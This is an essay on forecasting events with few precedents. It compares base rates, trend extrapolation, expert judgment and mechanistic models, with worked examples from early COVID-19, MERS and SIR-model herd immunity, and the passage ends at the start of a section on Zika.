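# When reasoning from mechanisms beats expert judgment in forecasting new crises, and what that means for forecasting AI

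## Four ways to forecast an event with few precedents

Most forecasting methods depend on repetition. An insurer can price a car policy because millions of drivers have already had accidents or avoided them. A new crisis, such as a pandemic from an unfamiliar virus, has few precedents, and so does a new technology such as advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters must then work from the frequency of roughly similar events, the current trend, the opinion of specialists, or a calculation based on the process that drives events. Epidemiologists and AI forecasters still debate when to prefer the calculation to the specialists' opinion.

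The four methods are easiest to compare on a single problem. A laboratory has identified a virus that recently began to infect people. Will it cause a pandemic?

### One new virus, four answers

To get a *frequency base rate*, a forecaster chooses a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and calculates the share in which the event happened. For a new virus, one obvious reference class is every virus already known to infect people. *A complete catalogue of human-infective RNA viruses* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists 239 species with RNA genomes, a group that includes influenza, measles and the coronaviruses. People catch 147 of these only from animals. Another 32 pass between people but have so far caused only outbreaks that died out. The other 60 either circulate permanently or can cause epidemics, which gives a base rate of 25%.

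The figure depends heavily on the choice of class. Once doctors know that the virus passes from person to person, the 147 animal-only species drop out and the share becomes 60 in 92, or 65%. Both figures are too high for a pandemic, because a species counts among the 60 if it has caused a local outbreak with thousands of cases. Comparing the number of pandemics with the number of newly found species gives a far lower figure. *Pattern of early human-to-human transmission of Wuhan 2019 novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (Riou and Althaus, 2020) names four influenza pandemics in the century or so before 2020, about one every 25 years. *Human viruses*, a 2012 review, reports that researchers find three or four new species of human virus a year. That makes about one pandemic for every 90 new species, or about 1%. This ratio is crude, because the influenza pandemics came from new strains of a species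 already on the list.

Every event belongs to many classes at once, a difficulty the logician John Venn described in 1876 (Beck, *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*). A narrower class resembles the case more closely, but it soon has too few members to give a reliable base rate. Researchers can narrow the class by the traits of the virus, and *Epidemiological characteristics of human-infective RNA viruses* reports that chikungunya, Ebola and Zika all met such criteria for epidemic potential before their large outbreaks. But these three cases are weak evidence that the criteria predict outbreaks unless we also know how many viruses met them and did not cause large outbreaks.

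*Trend extrapolation* continues a past curve forward without modelling what produces it. The World Health Organization (WHO) had reported 2,798 cases of the new Wuhan coronavirus by 27 January 2020, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2020). Two days later, the total was 6,065, adding Riou and Althaus's figures for China and the rest of the world. A straight line through those two points gives about 89,000 cases on 20 March. A curve that keeps doubling every 1.8 days, as the count did between those points, gives more than two trillion, nearly 300 times the number of people alive. The WHO's count had passed 200,000 by 19 March. Two data points are too few to show which curve to draw or when it will bend. Early counts are also poor data, because the share of infections that doctors detect and report keeps changing.

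*Expert judgment* is a forecast made by one or more people with subject knowledge, who need not use an explicit model. A virologist who answers "20%" may be drawing on a calculation, memories of an earlier outbreak or a sense of how far to trust the official figures, and nobody else can check how they reached the number. Such forecasts can still do well. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) notes that a model built from expert opinion was among the best performers in a US government contest to forecast the 2016/17 influenza season. Experts had a harder time with a new disease. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians. Their median forecast for British deaths by the end of the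 year was 30,000, and the official count reached 75,346. The public's median forecast was 20,000.

A *mechanistic base rate* is a starting probability or quantity calculated from the measured parameters of a known process rather than from the frequency of similar past events. For an infection, the process is transmission, and its main parameter is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people infected by one case under current conditions. Each generation of cases tends to be larger than the last if R stays above 1, and chains of infection die out if it stays below 1.

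Riou and Althaus estimated R for the Wuhan virus in January 2020 without relying on local case counts. Another team had used cases found abroad to estimate that between 1,000 and 9,700 people had caught the virus by 18 January. Riou and Althaus simulated about 2.1 million epidemics, varying R along with the time between one infection and the next, the number of people who first caught the virus from animals, and a parameter k for how unevenly people pass it on. (When k is low, a few "superspreaders" cause most of the infections.) They kept the simulations in which the number of infections fell within the other team's range. The values of R in those simulations centred on 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 3.8.

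That whole interval lies above 1, but a single case can still infect nobody. In a model of this kind, the probability q that a chain starting from one case dies out by chance solves the equation

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k).

With R at 2.2 and k at 0.54, the median estimate, q is about 0.59. The probability that ten independent chains would all die out is 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5%, and for thousands of cases it is practically zero. The outbreak was not going to end by chance, but it was much less clear whether people could end it. The coronavirus behind SARS had spread in a similar way in 2003, and health authorities stopped it after some 8,000 cases. Riou and Althaus therefore concluded only that a pandemic was possible, and added that the data did not yet allow reliable forecasts.

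The same reasoning can suggest that an outbreak is less dangerous than its trend implies. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) appeared in 2012. Cauchemez, Fraser and colleagues (2014), in *Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus*, found that the number of new case clusters was doubling every 90 days, which would mean about sixteen times as many after a year. But the small size of the clusters suggested that each case infected fewer than one other person on average (R below 1). When R is below 1, one introduction of the virus leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) cases. The average detected cluster had 2.7 cases, so R = 1 − 1/2.7 = 0.63. Hospitals had infection controls in place in many of these clusters, and the team estimated that R would be between 0.8 and 1.3 without them. They could not tell whether MERS could sustain itself among people or whether the growth came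 from an epidemic in animals that repeatedly infected people. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution*, a later analysis of virus sequences from 2013 to 2015, put R at 0.57, and MERS did not become a pandemic.

"Mechanistic base rate" is a working label for a practice with several names. Lauer and colleagues distinguish "mechanistic" or "biological" models from "statistical" or "phenomenological" ones, which assume the future will follow past patterns. Other fields use the terms "causal" or "process-based" models. The number is called a "base rate" here because it is a starting point that later evidence adjusts, though some forecasters would object to the term. Beck points out that a base rate was originally a real property of a population. For example, if 5% of people have red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having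 it. The share of past years in which North Korea tested a long-range missile is not a property of next year in that sense. A measured R arguably fits the older meaning, since it describes the outbreak in progress. But it is only as good as the model it is used in, and Lauer and colleagues warn that forecasts made with little data depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

### The inside and the outside view

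Psychologists also distinguish between forecasts that take the inside view and those that take the outside view, terms coined by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman traces the distinction to a team he was on in 1976 that was writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision-making. The team's members guessed that they needed about two more years. A colleague who knew of comparable teams then recalled that about 40% of them had never finished and that none had taken less than seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

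Kahneman and Dan Lovallo defined both terms in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). Someone who takes the inside view focuses on the case at hand: the plan, the obstacles, possible scenarios and the current trend. Someone who takes the outside view sets most of that aside, picks a class of similar cases and looks at how they turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argued that the inside view leads to optimism because people anchor on their own plans.

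The frequency base rate is a pure outside view, while trend extrapolation counts as an inside view under the 1993 definition. The mechanistic method does not fit neatly into either. Its inputs are details of the present case, such as how readily this virus passes between these people, but its equations come from studying many other epidemics, and there is no plan that could make the forecaster optimistic. Like the inside view, it cannot account for a factor the modeller leaves out, whereas the frequency of past outcomes reflects every factor that affected them.

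The meaning of "outside view" has also broadened. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, complained in 2021 that people were using it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts, intuitive corrections of suspected bias and the hunch that strange things do not happen. Beck repeats the warning, and the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* entry records a proposal to stop using both terms. Kokotajlo worried that these other methods were gaining undeserved credibility from the experiments that favour the outside view. Those experiments tested reference classes, so they don't support relying on a hunch.

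One reply was that most of these uses are still reference-class reasoning. A person who extends a twenty-year trend by five years relies on how such trends usually turn out, and a person who defers to a survey of experts relies on how experts usually compare with amateurs. The logic is fair, but the evidence is still missing, since few people who extend a trend have counted how often similar trends broke. As a rough test, if the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster can use the class as an analogy but not to estimate a frequency.

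### The broken leg

A forecaster may have a good frequency and also know of a cause that it leaves out. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the standard example, from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who learns this should cut the 90% to nearly zero. It is right to override the frequency here because the broken leg is certain, its effect is large and well understood, and the frequency didn't account for it.

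This was a concession by Meehl, whose main claim, in a 1954 book, was that statistical rules predict human behaviour at least as well as specialists who have the same information. Recht cites a later review of 136 such comparisons. The rules were better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly equal in 48%, and the specialists were substantially better in fewer than 6%. In another review, of 48 comparisons, the specialists did better in 10%. Meehl warned that people who may override a rule see broken-leg exceptions too often, and lose more accuracy through the false ones than they gain through the real ones.

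Meehl's comparisons concern problems such as parole and psychiatric treatment, where people can build a rule from many past cases. There are too few past pandemics for that, so it is unclear how far his warning applies to a new virus. But Meehl also distinguished *actuarial* rules, which rest on past rates, from the broader category of *mechanical* rules, which includes any fixed procedure for getting from data to an answer. A calculation from R is mechanical but not actuarial. Two people with the same inputs get the same result, and a critic can dispute each input. This gives some protection against imaginary broken legs, the supposed exceptions people use to justify overriding a rule, although choosing the model still requires judgment.

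Beck advises leaving the base rate only when the underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and gives inflation after COVID-19 as an example. Yearly inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate was 20% or zero depending on the window. (Zero is rarely a sensible forecast. A common correction, the rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which turns 0 in 30 into 1 in 32, or 3%.) Hardly any of those years contained a global pandemic, and forecasters who kept to the base rate, including Beck, missed the surge, though the need to abandon it was harder to see in 2020 than in hindsight.

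### How to decide who forecast better

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose ten new viruses appear and one causes a pandemic. A forecaster who gives every virus a 10% chance scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 on each of the nine that don't cause a pandemic and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 on the one that does, for an average of 0.09. A second forecaster measures R, gives those nine viruses 2% and the pandemic virus 70%, and averages (9 × 0.0004 + 0.09)/10, or about 0.009.

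Forecasters can expect their best (lowest) score when they state the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is t and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − t)² + t(1 − t), which is lowest when p equals t.

The *log score* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it ignores the rest of the forecast. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. The Winton Centre's *New blog* recounts that in February 2020 a group of superforecasters (people selected for a strong record in scored forecasting tournaments) put 3% on the WHO's count passing 200,000 within a month. The count did pass 200,000, which gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.94 and a log score of 3.5. At 0.1% the Brier score would have risen only to 0.998, while the log score would have doubled to 6.9. At 0% the log score would have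 been infinite. The log score is more informative for rare disasters, where the difference between 3% and 0.1% can decide whether anyone prepares. Neither score can show from one question that a forecaster is bad, since events with a true chance of 3% do sometimes happen.

Forecasters often give a range for a quantity. *Interval coverage* is the share of these ranges that contain the true value, and for ranges given with 75% confidence it should be about three in four. When Recchia and colleagues asked their experts for such ranges on four questions, between 36% and 57% of the experts gave ranges that contained the answer, depending on the question, compared with 8% to 20% of the public. However, a range is more likely to contain the answer if it is wide. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports five pooled forecasts by US experts of deaths in 2020,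 each with a 90% range. All five ranges contained the eventual 336,802, but their lower ends went down to 6,000 and their upper ends up to 1.7 million. All five forecasts were also of the same number, so they are much weaker evidence than five independent successes.

A score means little without a *naive baseline*, the score that a simple rule would have earned on the same questions. In the example of the ten viruses, the flat 10% can serve as the baseline, and the rival's error is about 90% smaller than the baseline's. The choice of questions matters as much. Recht argues that Meehl's contest was nearly decided in advance, because the rule with the best past average is bound to do well when everyone agrees to judge by averages and the future resembles the past. A contest over weekly case counts has the same bias. It contains many ordinary weeks and few turning points, so a method that is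 good only at turning points can lose on average and still be the one a health ministry most needs.

Scenario projections should not be scored as forecasts. Lauer and colleagues define a forecast as a quantitative statement about something not yet observed, conditional on data already observed. A *scenario projection* states what would happen under stated assumptions. For example, with R fixed at 2.2, one case leads to about 2,700 new cases in the tenth generation if nobody changes their behaviour. But people do change their behaviour, sometimes because of the projection. Lauer and colleagues call this the forecasting feedback loop. A warning that prompts a successful intervention will look like an error afterwards. To address this, they propose publishing several forecasts under different interventions. Mechanistic models may be best suited to this task because an intervention can be represented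 directly as a change in R. A fair judge would then score the forecast whose assumptions came true.

These rules let us identify when forecasts from mechanisms have been more accurate than forecasts from frequencies, trends or experts on the same question at the same time. Mechanisms did better in some cases from epidemics, climate and nuclear proliferation and worse in others. From these cases we can derive conditions for trusting a mechanism. We can also ask which AI questions resemble the cases where mechanisms did better. How fast a new capability becomes cheap, how fast firms adopt it and how fast the most advanced systems improve depend on different processes, and researchers have measured some of these much better than others.

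## Early growth: COVID-19 in the first months of 2020

When a new virus starts to spread, nearly everyone can still catch it, so infections grow by a roughly constant factor each week. At this stage a forecaster needs little more than a starting count and the time it takes to double, called the doubling time. Both were hard to measure in early 2020, but they could be estimated. Several groups of skilled forecasters still expected far fewer cases than appeared.

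### Doubling and delay

A count that starts at N₀ and doubles every d days will, after t days, reach

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

One hundred infections that double every five days become 6,400 in 30 days. With a doubling time of four days they become about 18,000, and with three days 102,400. Small errors in the doubling time, d, therefore turn into large errors in the forecast. To estimate d, a forecaster needs two counts, N₁ and N₂, taken t days apart, and can then calculate d = t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁).

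The doubling time of an epidemic can be calculated from how it spreads. If each case infects R others, and an average of g days passes between a person's infection and the infections they cause, new infections multiply by R every g days and double every g × ln 2 / ln R days. Riou and Althaus's central estimate of R for Wuhan was 2.2. With that value and an illustrative gap of one week, infections double about every six days.

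Reported cases trail infections because people take time to fall ill and then to get a diagnosis. *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues, 2020) assumes a delay of about ten days, with five or six from infection to symptoms and four or five from symptoms to detection. An epidemic that doubles every five days grows fourfold in that time, so even a health service that eventually finds every case will have counted only a quarter of the infections so far. Mild cases that nobody tests widen the gap.

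This problem distorts the growth rate less than the level. If doctors always find the same share of infections, reported cases double as fast as infections do, with a ten-day delay. But reported cases grow faster than infections when a country expands its testing, and more slowly when its laboratories reach capacity.

### Estimating Wuhan's outbreak from exported cases

By 16 January 2020, Chinese authorities had confirmed 41 cases in Wuhan, most of them linked to a seafood market that had been closed since 1 January. Thailand had found two cases in travellers from the city, and Japan had found one. Imai and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated how large the outbreak had to be for three cases to turn up abroad.

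The team first estimated the chance that a given person from the area would fly abroad on a given day. Wuhan's airport served about 19 million people and had about 3,301 departing international passengers a day, so the chance was 3,301/19,000,000, or about 1 in 5,760. An infected person could travel on any of the ten days between infection and detection, which raised the chance of detection abroad to about 1 in 576. Each case found abroad implied about 576 cases in total, so three implied about 1,730. Using a statistical fit, the team estimated that 1,723 people had developed symptoms by 12 January, about 40 times the official count.

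The 95% interval ran from 427 to 4,471 cases. It is this wide because the estimate is based on only three cases found abroad. If Wuhan had 427 cases, we would expect 0.7 of them to appear abroad, and if it had 4,471, we would expect 7.8, so a count of three is possible either way.

The team also varied the inputs. The estimate fell to 996 if the airport served only the city's 11 million people, and rose to 2,155 with an eight-day detection window. If only two of the exported cases were genuine, the estimate was 1,149, and even the lower end of its interval, 190, was more than four times the 44 cases then reported worldwide.

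Other assumptions could have biased the estimate in either direction. It may have been too low because foreign visitors to Wuhan had less time to catch the virus than residents did, and some infected travellers may have returned home before anyone detected them. It may have been too high if sick people travelled in search of better hospitals, or if wealthier people, who fly more, had more contact with the source. The estimate also left out mild infections, because the cases found abroad were ill enough for hospital.

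A second report with the same title, *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), estimated 4,000 cases by 18 January, within the range of 1,000 to 9,700 that Riou and Althaus later used to estimate R. It cautioned against inferring that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because there were still very few exported cases, they were confirmed and reported late, and information on when patients fell ill was incomplete. Ferguson, who led the Imperial group, and colleagues noted that the official count had risen tenfold, to 440, by 22 January. The count moved a long way toward the estimate of 1,723 within a week, though this doesn't prove the estimate was right, because the rise mixed new infections with better detection of old ones.

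This calculation was mechanistic but did not model transmission. It needed only travel, population and the delay before detection. Airlines and census-takers had already measured the first two, and earlier work on SARS and MERS supplied a guess for the incubation period. Unlike any extrapolation of the official count, the inputs did not depend on how many people Wuhan's hospitals had tested. A single market was an unlikely source for so many cases, and the team advised that sustained spread between people "should not be ruled out".

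### The 3% forecast

On 20 February, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases by 20 March. The total that day was 75,748, up 548 from the day before. Another 548 cases a day for 29 days would have brought the total to about 92,000, so 200,000 looked unlikely.

The global case total combined two very different epidemics. The WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 20 February lists 74,675 cases in China, including 399 new ones, compared with 1,820 new cases in a day in WHO figures a week earlier. Wuhan was under lockdown, and the Chinese outbreak was slowing. Outside China, cases had risen from 447 to 1,073 in a week but were still only 1.4% of the total. The sum of a large, nearly flat number and a small, fast-growing one looks nearly flat until the small one catches up.

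Changes in the Chinese figures made the pattern even harder to see. According to Good Judgment Open, from 17 February the forecasting question included patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test, which added thousands of cases to the total. By 20 February China had dropped that category, and the WHO expected some of those cases to disappear from the count.

The table compares two simple forecasts for 20 March. The straight-line forecast adds the latest daily increase to the combined total for each remaining day. The split forecast assumes that China's count stays fixed and that cases elsewhere keep doubling at their recent rate. That rate is measured over the previous week for the forecasts made on 20 February and 12 March, over three days for 23 February, and over two weeks for 5 March.

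| Date of forecast | Cases in China | Cases elsewhere | Doubling time elsewhere | Straight line, 20 March | Split forecast, 20 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 74,675 | 1,073 | 5.5 days | 92,000 | 115,000 |
| 23 February | 77,042 | 1,769 | 4.2 days | 105,000 | 212,000 |
| 5 March | 80,565 | 14,768 | 3.7 days | 129,000 | 326,000 |
| 12 March | 80,981 | 44,279 | 4.4 days | 179,000 | 236,000 |

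The WHO's worldwide case count passed 200,000 on 19 March, reaching 209,839, with 128,665 of those cases outside China. The next day it was 234,073.

On 20 February, the split forecast was also well below 200,000. The evidence for growth abroad was weak, since 621 of the 1,073 cases outside China were on one cruise ship, the *Diamond Princess*. For the total to reach 200,000, cases outside China had to double every 4.2 days for a month. If a week separates one infection from the next, that requires an R of about 3.2, which is high but inside Riou and Althaus's interval of 1.4 to 3.8. Expanded testing could also make reported cases grow faster than infections. A forecaster who reasoned this way would probably have put the chance of reaching 200,000 below half, but would have struggled to justify a chance as low as 3%.

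The same WHO report listed Iran's first two reported cases, both fatal. It also gave an estimate that the virus killed 0.94% of the people it infected, with an interval from 0.37% to 2.9%. By the same logic as the Wuhan estimate, two deaths imply about 210 infections, or between 70 and 540 across the interval, before allowing for chance variation in so few deaths. Those infected must have caught the virus well before 20 February, so Iran probably had a large undetected outbreak. Four weeks later it had reported 17,361 cases.

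By 23 February the split forecast passed 200,000, but it was based on only three days of growth. The evidence for a total above 200,000 was much stronger by 5 March. The WHO count outside China had grown almost fourteenfold in two weeks, doubling every 3.7 days, and even doubling every five days would have been enough to pass 200,000. Yet the Winton Centre reports that two weeks after the 3% forecast, the superforecasters saw no reason to revise their view. Their confidence in a total between 100,000 and 200,000 peaked at 96% in early March, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020).

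On 13 March, two days after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, they still put 86% on that range and 13% on a higher total. Eurasia Group explained in its commentary that cases were rising by about 7,000 a day and would reach around 190,000 at that rate, but that wider spread and more testing could easily push the total past 200,000. The split forecast from the WHO figures of 12 March gives 236,000, within 1% of the number eventually reported. The close match was partly luck, since the 5 March version overshot by almost 40% when growth slowed, but both versions were on the correct side of the threshold.

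Forecasters could have separated China from the rest of the world without hindsight, because the WHO printed separate totals for them on the front page of these reports. There was also a reason to separate them, because strict controls had cut transmission in China while most other countries had not yet imposed any. The two populations therefore had different values of R and needed separate curves.

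Some observers, including Law (2020) in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, counted the forecast as a success, since the forecasters had chosen the range of 100,000 to 200,000 in early February and the total passed 200,000 only one day before the deadline. The range was a good rough guess at the size of the outbreak, made when China had reported about 24,000 cases, but the probability assigned to it was poor because the forecasters became more certain just as the evidence against it grew.

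Another crowd, on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, had a better question because it covered only cases outside China, where the epidemic was growing. The final median forecast for 2 March in Metaculus' *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China* (2020) was 7,847, against an outcome of 9,171, but this was an easy forecast to make a day ahead. Over the whole question, the crowd scored −13.9 on a scale where an uninformed guess earns zero, so isolating the growing part of the epidemic did not by itself produce good forecasts.

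### What modelling experts expected

Most of the superforecasters were not disease specialists, but Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich put similar questions to people who were. They defined an expert as someone who had spent much of their career building or interpreting models of infectious disease. They ran 13 weekly surveys between 18 February and 12 May 2020 (McAndrew and Reich 2020, *COVID19 expert survey*). In all, 41 experts took part, with 15 to 22 answering each time. One question in the first survey was whether the United States would have more than 100 confirmed cases by 1 April (McAndrew, *Aggregating Expert Opinion on COVID-19*). The country had 15 at the time and 7,087 by 19 March.

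Every Monday and Tuesday the experts forecast the number of US cases that would be confirmed by Sunday. McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probability distributions, with equal weights, into one pooled forecast. In the first four surveys its median was 51% too low on average, according to *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. That is equivalent to missing one doubling of cases in a forecast that looked less than a week ahead. In the next nine surveys the average error was 2.5%, although overestimates and underestimates could cancel out in that figure. From 9 March the experts received weekly feedback on their forecasts, and the data were also improving.

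Despite the low medians, the pooled 90% interval contained the true number all 13 times. McAndrew and Reich suggest that the intervals may have been too wide. We can't conclude this from the record alone, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also score 13 out of 13 about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). Pooling helped because it preserved the experts' disagreements. The individual forecasts were much weaker. In each of the first five surveys, the median expert scored worse on weekly cases than an "unskilled" benchmark that gave equal probability to every value between the lowest and highest that any expert had proposed.

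The same experts were more accurate about how far the virus could eventually spread than about the next Sunday's count. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they collectively gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year. A computer model the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The official toll was about four times the model's figure.

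Models also underestimated hidden infections, as experts did, because modeling how the virus spread could not make up for the lack of testing in the United States. From March to late April, the experts' pooled medians implied that the country had detected between 6% and 16% of infections, in line with models published at the time. Three of four later reconstructions gave much larger epidemics, and some suggested that the detected share had been as low as 0.1%. For early March, later estimates of infections were 100 to 1,000 times higher than those made at the time, though the later estimates are themselves uncertain.

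One forecast from these surveys became notorious. FiveThirtyEight reported that on 16 and 17 March the experts expected about 20,000 US cases by 29 March, with an 80% interval from 10,500 to 81,500. Power Line repeated these figures, and Axios' *Even the best coronavirus scenario is terrible* (2020) gave the same interval for the end of the month. The count on 29 March was 122,653 by one tally and 139,000 according to Hot Air (2020), six to seven times the central forecast.

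Critics replied that FiveThirtyEight had the date wrong. McAndrew and Reich's regular question asked about the coming Sunday, 22 March, and the count on 23 March was 42,152. If the forecast was for 22 March, the experts were too low by a factor of two, and their interval contained the outcome. FiveThirtyEight's staff stood by their date and reportedly explained that the 29 March question was missing from the published survey summary. This is plausible because the surveys asked several questions a week and the researchers' journal article covers only some of them. FiveThirtyEight was probably right, but the published material doesn't settle the matter.

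Even if the larger error is real, it is weaker evidence about epidemiology than it seems, because the experts had to forecast the growth of testing as well as infection. According to Hot Air, the United States was running 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day when they answered and 100,000 a day by 29 March. A week later, with the expansion under way, their forecast for 29 March was 117,000 cases. The Metaculus crowd made the same mistake on a similar question about cases in the Americas on 27 March, and its mid-March median was also too low by a factor of about six.

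### Exponential growth bias and the pull of the base rate

People tend to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor, often because they picture it growing by a constant amount. Psychologists call this *exponential growth bias*. The commentary's calculation, which added 7,000 cases a day to reach 190,000, is an example of growth by a constant amount, though the forecasters themselves may have reasoned differently.

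Surveys of the public are consistent with a strong bias. Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey from mid-March 2020 in which people forecast their country's COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year. Actual deaths passed the median forecast 16 days later. Recchia and colleagues also put the questions from their survey of British experts to 2,086 members of the public, whose median forecast of deaths was even further below the official count than the experts' was.

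When asked how many people in Britain would catch the virus by the end of the year, the experts gave a median of 4 million and the public 250,000. The best estimate was later about 6.4 million. The public greatly underestimated infections but overestimated how deadly the virus was, with a median of 40 deaths per 1,000 infections in Britain, compared with 9.5 among the experts and a later estimate of 11.8. These two errors partly cancelled out in the forecast of deaths, which made the public look better informed than it was.

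The most numerate quarter of the public forecast infections better than the public as a whole, but worse than the experts. The typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 26 among the whole public, 8 among the most numerate quarter and 3 among the experts. These errors are not a clean measure of exponential growth bias, because some people may have confused infections with confirmed cases, and any forecast for December also depended on lockdowns and behaviour. A clean test would state the growth rate and ask only for the arithmetic.

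The bias also probably doesn't explain why professional epidemic modelers made low forecasts. It is more likely that forecasters moved too slowly from the base rate. Most new outbreaks fade, so expecting a new one to fade is usually right, and investigating each one closely takes time and is rarely useful. But a forecast is unlikely to beat the base rate unless someone does that work. Forecasting platforms that average a person's score over the time a question is open give little extra credit for being right a few days before everyone else.

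Even a short delay matters when growth is exponential. Between 20 February and 5 March, while a careful forecaster waited for firmer evidence, cases outside China multiplied by almost fourteen. A forecaster who reasons from the mechanism still faces uncertainty but can know in advance which number to watch. In February that number was the doubling time of cases outside China, which anyone could update in a minute from the WHO's daily report.

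### Warnings, false alarms and decisions

Some specialists also saw the danger early. On 17 January, the Imperial group warned of a much larger outbreak. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, published the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm's view that the world was clearly in a pandemic while the WHO was still resisting the word. Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, told Law that experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger", but he thought they might be less good at adapting to what followed.

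The outsiders' record is hard to score because few of them gave probabilities. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, discusses the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who was telling people in February 2020 to prepare for the coronavirus. She had issued a similar warning about Ebola in 2014, citing an official projection of a million cases within months, but only about 30,000 occurred. Someone who warns about every serious outbreak will be early for the one that becomes a pandemic, so we would need to count all their other warnings to judge their skill.

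Alexander argues that this is the wrong way to judge Tufekci. In his view, the scale of the pandemic was very hard to predict in mid-February, and even the stock market, where investors had large sums at stake, reached a record high on 12 February. He thinks officials and journalists failed mainly by treating "probably not a disaster" as a reason to do nothing. His other example is the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and urged readers to stock up on essentials. Her advice was right even though her main forecast was wrong.

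A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss L is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of the disaster. The loss has to be more than ten times the cost if the probability is 10%, and more than 33 times if it is 3%. Cheap measures such as stockpiling masks could still pass the stricter test, given the loss from a global pandemic.

Prediction still matters under this rule. Alexander's examples use probabilities of 10% or 20%, while the superforecasters had given 3% for a total that the pandemic later far exceeded. Expensive measures such as closing schools may be justified at 20% but not at 3%. Governments also can't take such measures for each of the three or four new human viruses that researchers find every year, and repeated false alarms make the public trust them less.

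Alexander's claim that prediction was hard holds for 20 February, when a forecaster who separated China from the rest of the world would still have expected a total of around 115,000 cases. It doesn't hold for early March, because by then cases outside China were doubling faster than was needed for the total to reach 200,000. The superforecasters were close to their peak confidence at that point that the total would stay below 200,000.

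## Turning points: immunity, susceptibility and competing strains

A forecast that assumes cases will keep doubling fails when growth slows, and the curve of past cases gives little warning of the change. Forecasters can sometimes anticipate it. For an infection that leaves people immune, they can track how many people can still catch it, and when two strains of a virus compete, they can track each strain separately. Both methods have predicted reversals before they appeared in the case counts, but they have predicted the direction of a change more reliably than its date or size.

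### How an epidemic runs out of people

The standard model of an epidemic, which W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. Lauer and colleagues call it the SIR model, after the groups' initials. Susceptible people become infectious when they catch the disease, and later recover. The simplest version assumes that recovered people stay immune for life and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

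Suppose that S of the N people in a population are susceptible and I are infectious. The two numbers then change each day by

change in S = −βSI/N

change in I = βSI/N − γI.

Here β is the number of people one infectious person would infect in a day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, so a single case in a fully susceptible population infects β/γ people, which epidemiologists call R₀. As immunity builds up, more of each case's contacts are with people who can't catch the disease, and the current R falls to R₀ × S/N.

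Infections peak when R reaches 1, which happens when the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R₀. The immune share is then

1 − 1/R₀,

which is the *herd immunity threshold*. It is 50% for a disease with an R₀ of 2. For measles, with an R₀ usually put at 12 to 18, it is 92% to 94%. A forecaster who knows R₀ and the number of people already infected can estimate how near the peak is while cases are still rising.

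The epidemic continues past the threshold because many people are infectious then, and each still infects almost one other person. If everyone starts out susceptible, the share z who eventually catch the disease solves 1 − z = e^(−R₀z). With an R₀ of 1.81, the threshold is 45%, but the epidemic infects about 74% of the population before it ends.

The same equations link the number of susceptible people to the size of the next outbreak. If measles has an R₀ of 15, cases can grow only when more than 6.7% of people are susceptible. If 8% are susceptible, R starts at 1.2 and an outbreak infects about 2.5% of the population. At 10%, R starts at 1.5 and the outbreak infects about 5.8%, more than twice as many people.

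*Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases Under Declining Vaccination in the US* (Kiang, Bubar and colleagues, 2025) simulated measles state by state and found a similarly steep effect. The model projected about 850,000 US cases over 25 years at existing vaccination rates, and about 11 million with 10% less vaccination. These are scenario projections that will take decades to check. Unvaccinated people also often live near one another, so a country can be above the threshold on average while some of its towns are far below it.

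### Zika burns out

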